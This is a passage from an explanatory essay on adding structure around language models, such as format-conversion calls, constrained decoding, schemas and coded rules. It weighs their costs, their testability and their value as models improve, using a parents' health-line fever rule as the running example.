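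An operator can also use two calls, one to answer freely and one to convert the answer into the required format. This recovered most of the accuracy that the open models in Lee and colleagues' study had lost relative to free text. The two-call method did significantly better than a single formatted reply in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worse in two. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before a single formatted reply raised accuracy more on average, but did significantly worse in 11 of the 72 comparisons.

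For the health line, this suggests letting the model work through a rambling message before it fills in the fields. That step matters less for a simple reply such as "38.4".

### Calls, delay and upkeep

Structure can add work for the model or remove it:

| Structure | Measured cost or saving |
|---|---|
| Second call to convert the format (Lee and colleagues) | About twice as many tokens |
| Free reasoning before a constrained formula, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Banerjee and colleagues) | 159 tokens instead of 27 |
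| Switch to a constrained answer within one reply (Nguyen and colleagues) | Fewer than 15 extra tokens |
| Travel-planning procedure in code (Qiu and colleagues) | 10.2 steps instead of 14.0 |
| One combined tool for a shop's returns (Qiu and colleagues) | 2 tool calls instead of 11 |

A coded procedure can reduce model calls because the model doesn't have to choose the next step after every result. In the shop example, Qiu and colleagues combined several small operations, such as checking stock and looking up a price, into one tool that runs them in a fixed order. They also report that giving the model only the instructions for its current task cut token use by up to 66.7%, though this is an internal company measurement.

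Constrained decoding adds some calculation to every token, and more complex grammars require more calculation, but the delay need not be large. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) presents a version that does part of the work in advance and often generated text faster than a model without constraints.

The larger burden is often the time people spend writing and maintaining the rules. Qiu and colleagues reduce this time by having a model draft the code from a description and by keeping a library of past procedures to adapt, but someone who knows the work still has to correct the draft. When the NHS changes its fever advice, the health line's operator may have to update the rule, the schema, the message templates and the tests. If the questions for the model change, the operator also has to test the reading step again.

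Oota and colleagues found that the best executor differed between household and programming tasks, and sometimes between models on the same benchmark. An operator who changes models may therefore have to choose the executor again.

Requests outside the plan create a different problem. BoundaryML's *structured outputs create false confidence*, a post by a company that sells a competing approach, describes a system that extracts data from photos of receipts. If a user sends a photo of an elephant, the model should be able to reply that it isn't a receipt, but a schema with fields only for a shop and a total gives it no way to do so. Similarly, if a father called the health line about his own fever and the schema required a baby's date of birth, the software would force the model to supply one. The operator can avoid this by allowing an empty value and adding a field for "this request doesn't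 fit", but the model still has to use that field when it should.

### What the operator gains

A fixed format makes the form of the output repeatable, but the content can vary as much as before. Tam and colleagues tested each format with nine slightly different wordings of the prompt. On the word problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores had a standard deviation of 2.8 points in text and 12.0 in JSON. Repeatable decisions require code such as the fever rule, which always returns the same label for the same facts.

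The operator can also test the rule on every input before the first call, and a schema allows some testing of how the code handles the model's output. If `seems_hot` can only be true, false or empty, the operator can test what the code does with each value, but these tests don't show which value the model will return.

Fixed steps also make errors easier to locate. If a parent complains that the health line gave the wrong advice, a reviewer can find the first wrong entry, provided the system stores the parent's words, the extracted facts, the version of the rule, the label and the final message. Better questions or a confirmation step can prevent wrong facts, changing the rule can correct wrong labels, and a template can keep the message from being softened. With free generation, the reviewer has only the conversation and perhaps some written reasoning, which may leave out what influenced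 the answer.

Conversations with this kind of structure can still feel natural. In the therapy trial, users rated the chatbot with fixed stages the most natural of the three.

### Whether stronger models make outside structure unnecessary

The main argument against investing in structure is that models will soon follow written rules well enough without it. Several results suggest they will. When the safety rules were given only in the prompt, GPT-5 followed them in nearly all its running plans, far more often than Qwen3.5 did. The newer closed models in Lee and colleagues' study lost no accuracy when asked to use a particular format. For code generation, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that a well-matched constraint helped the small Gemma-2-2B more than the much larger Qwen-2.5-32B.

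In two studies that ran the same set-up with weaker and stronger models, the added structure helped the weaker model more. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the gate added far more for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite than for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. CRANE raised the share of correct formulas over free reasoning by five points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and three for QwQ-32B, a small difference. Larger models still made format errors, however. Constrained decoding produced more complete outputs even with Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3-32B, the largest models that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

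Some structure exists only to compensate for a model's weakness. If a model can reason well and write valid JSON in one reply, the operator no longer needs a second call to convert the format. A rule about who may receive a refund is different because the shop wants it to hold on every call, which a high average success rate doesn't ensure. A model that handles 1,000 cases a day and breaks the rule in 0.2% of them breaks it about twice a day.

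Better models also make the remaining failures harder to measure. About 300 trial calls without an error can rule out a failure rate above 1%, but ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The operator would have to repeat the trials for each new version of the model, whereas the fever rule needs the same number of tests whichever model is used.

However, guaranteeing that code will apply a rule helps little if the rule is incomplete. `young_baby_rule` moves on when a baby has a normal temperature but is hard to wake, whereas a strong model would probably recognise the danger. If such cases are more common than the model's lapses, parents could be safer with the model alone. Finding out which is safer for a particular service requires comparing both kinds of error on the same calls.

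An operator can also combine the code and the model by letting the model raise the level of urgency but never lower it. If the code returns `URGENT_ADVICE`, the parent gets that advice whatever the model outputs. If only the model flags a concern, the call goes to a nurse. This keeps the guarantee for the cases the rule covers and uses the model's judgement in the others. It also produces more unnecessary referrals, which the operator would have to count, since a model that flagged every baby would soon overwhelm the nurses.
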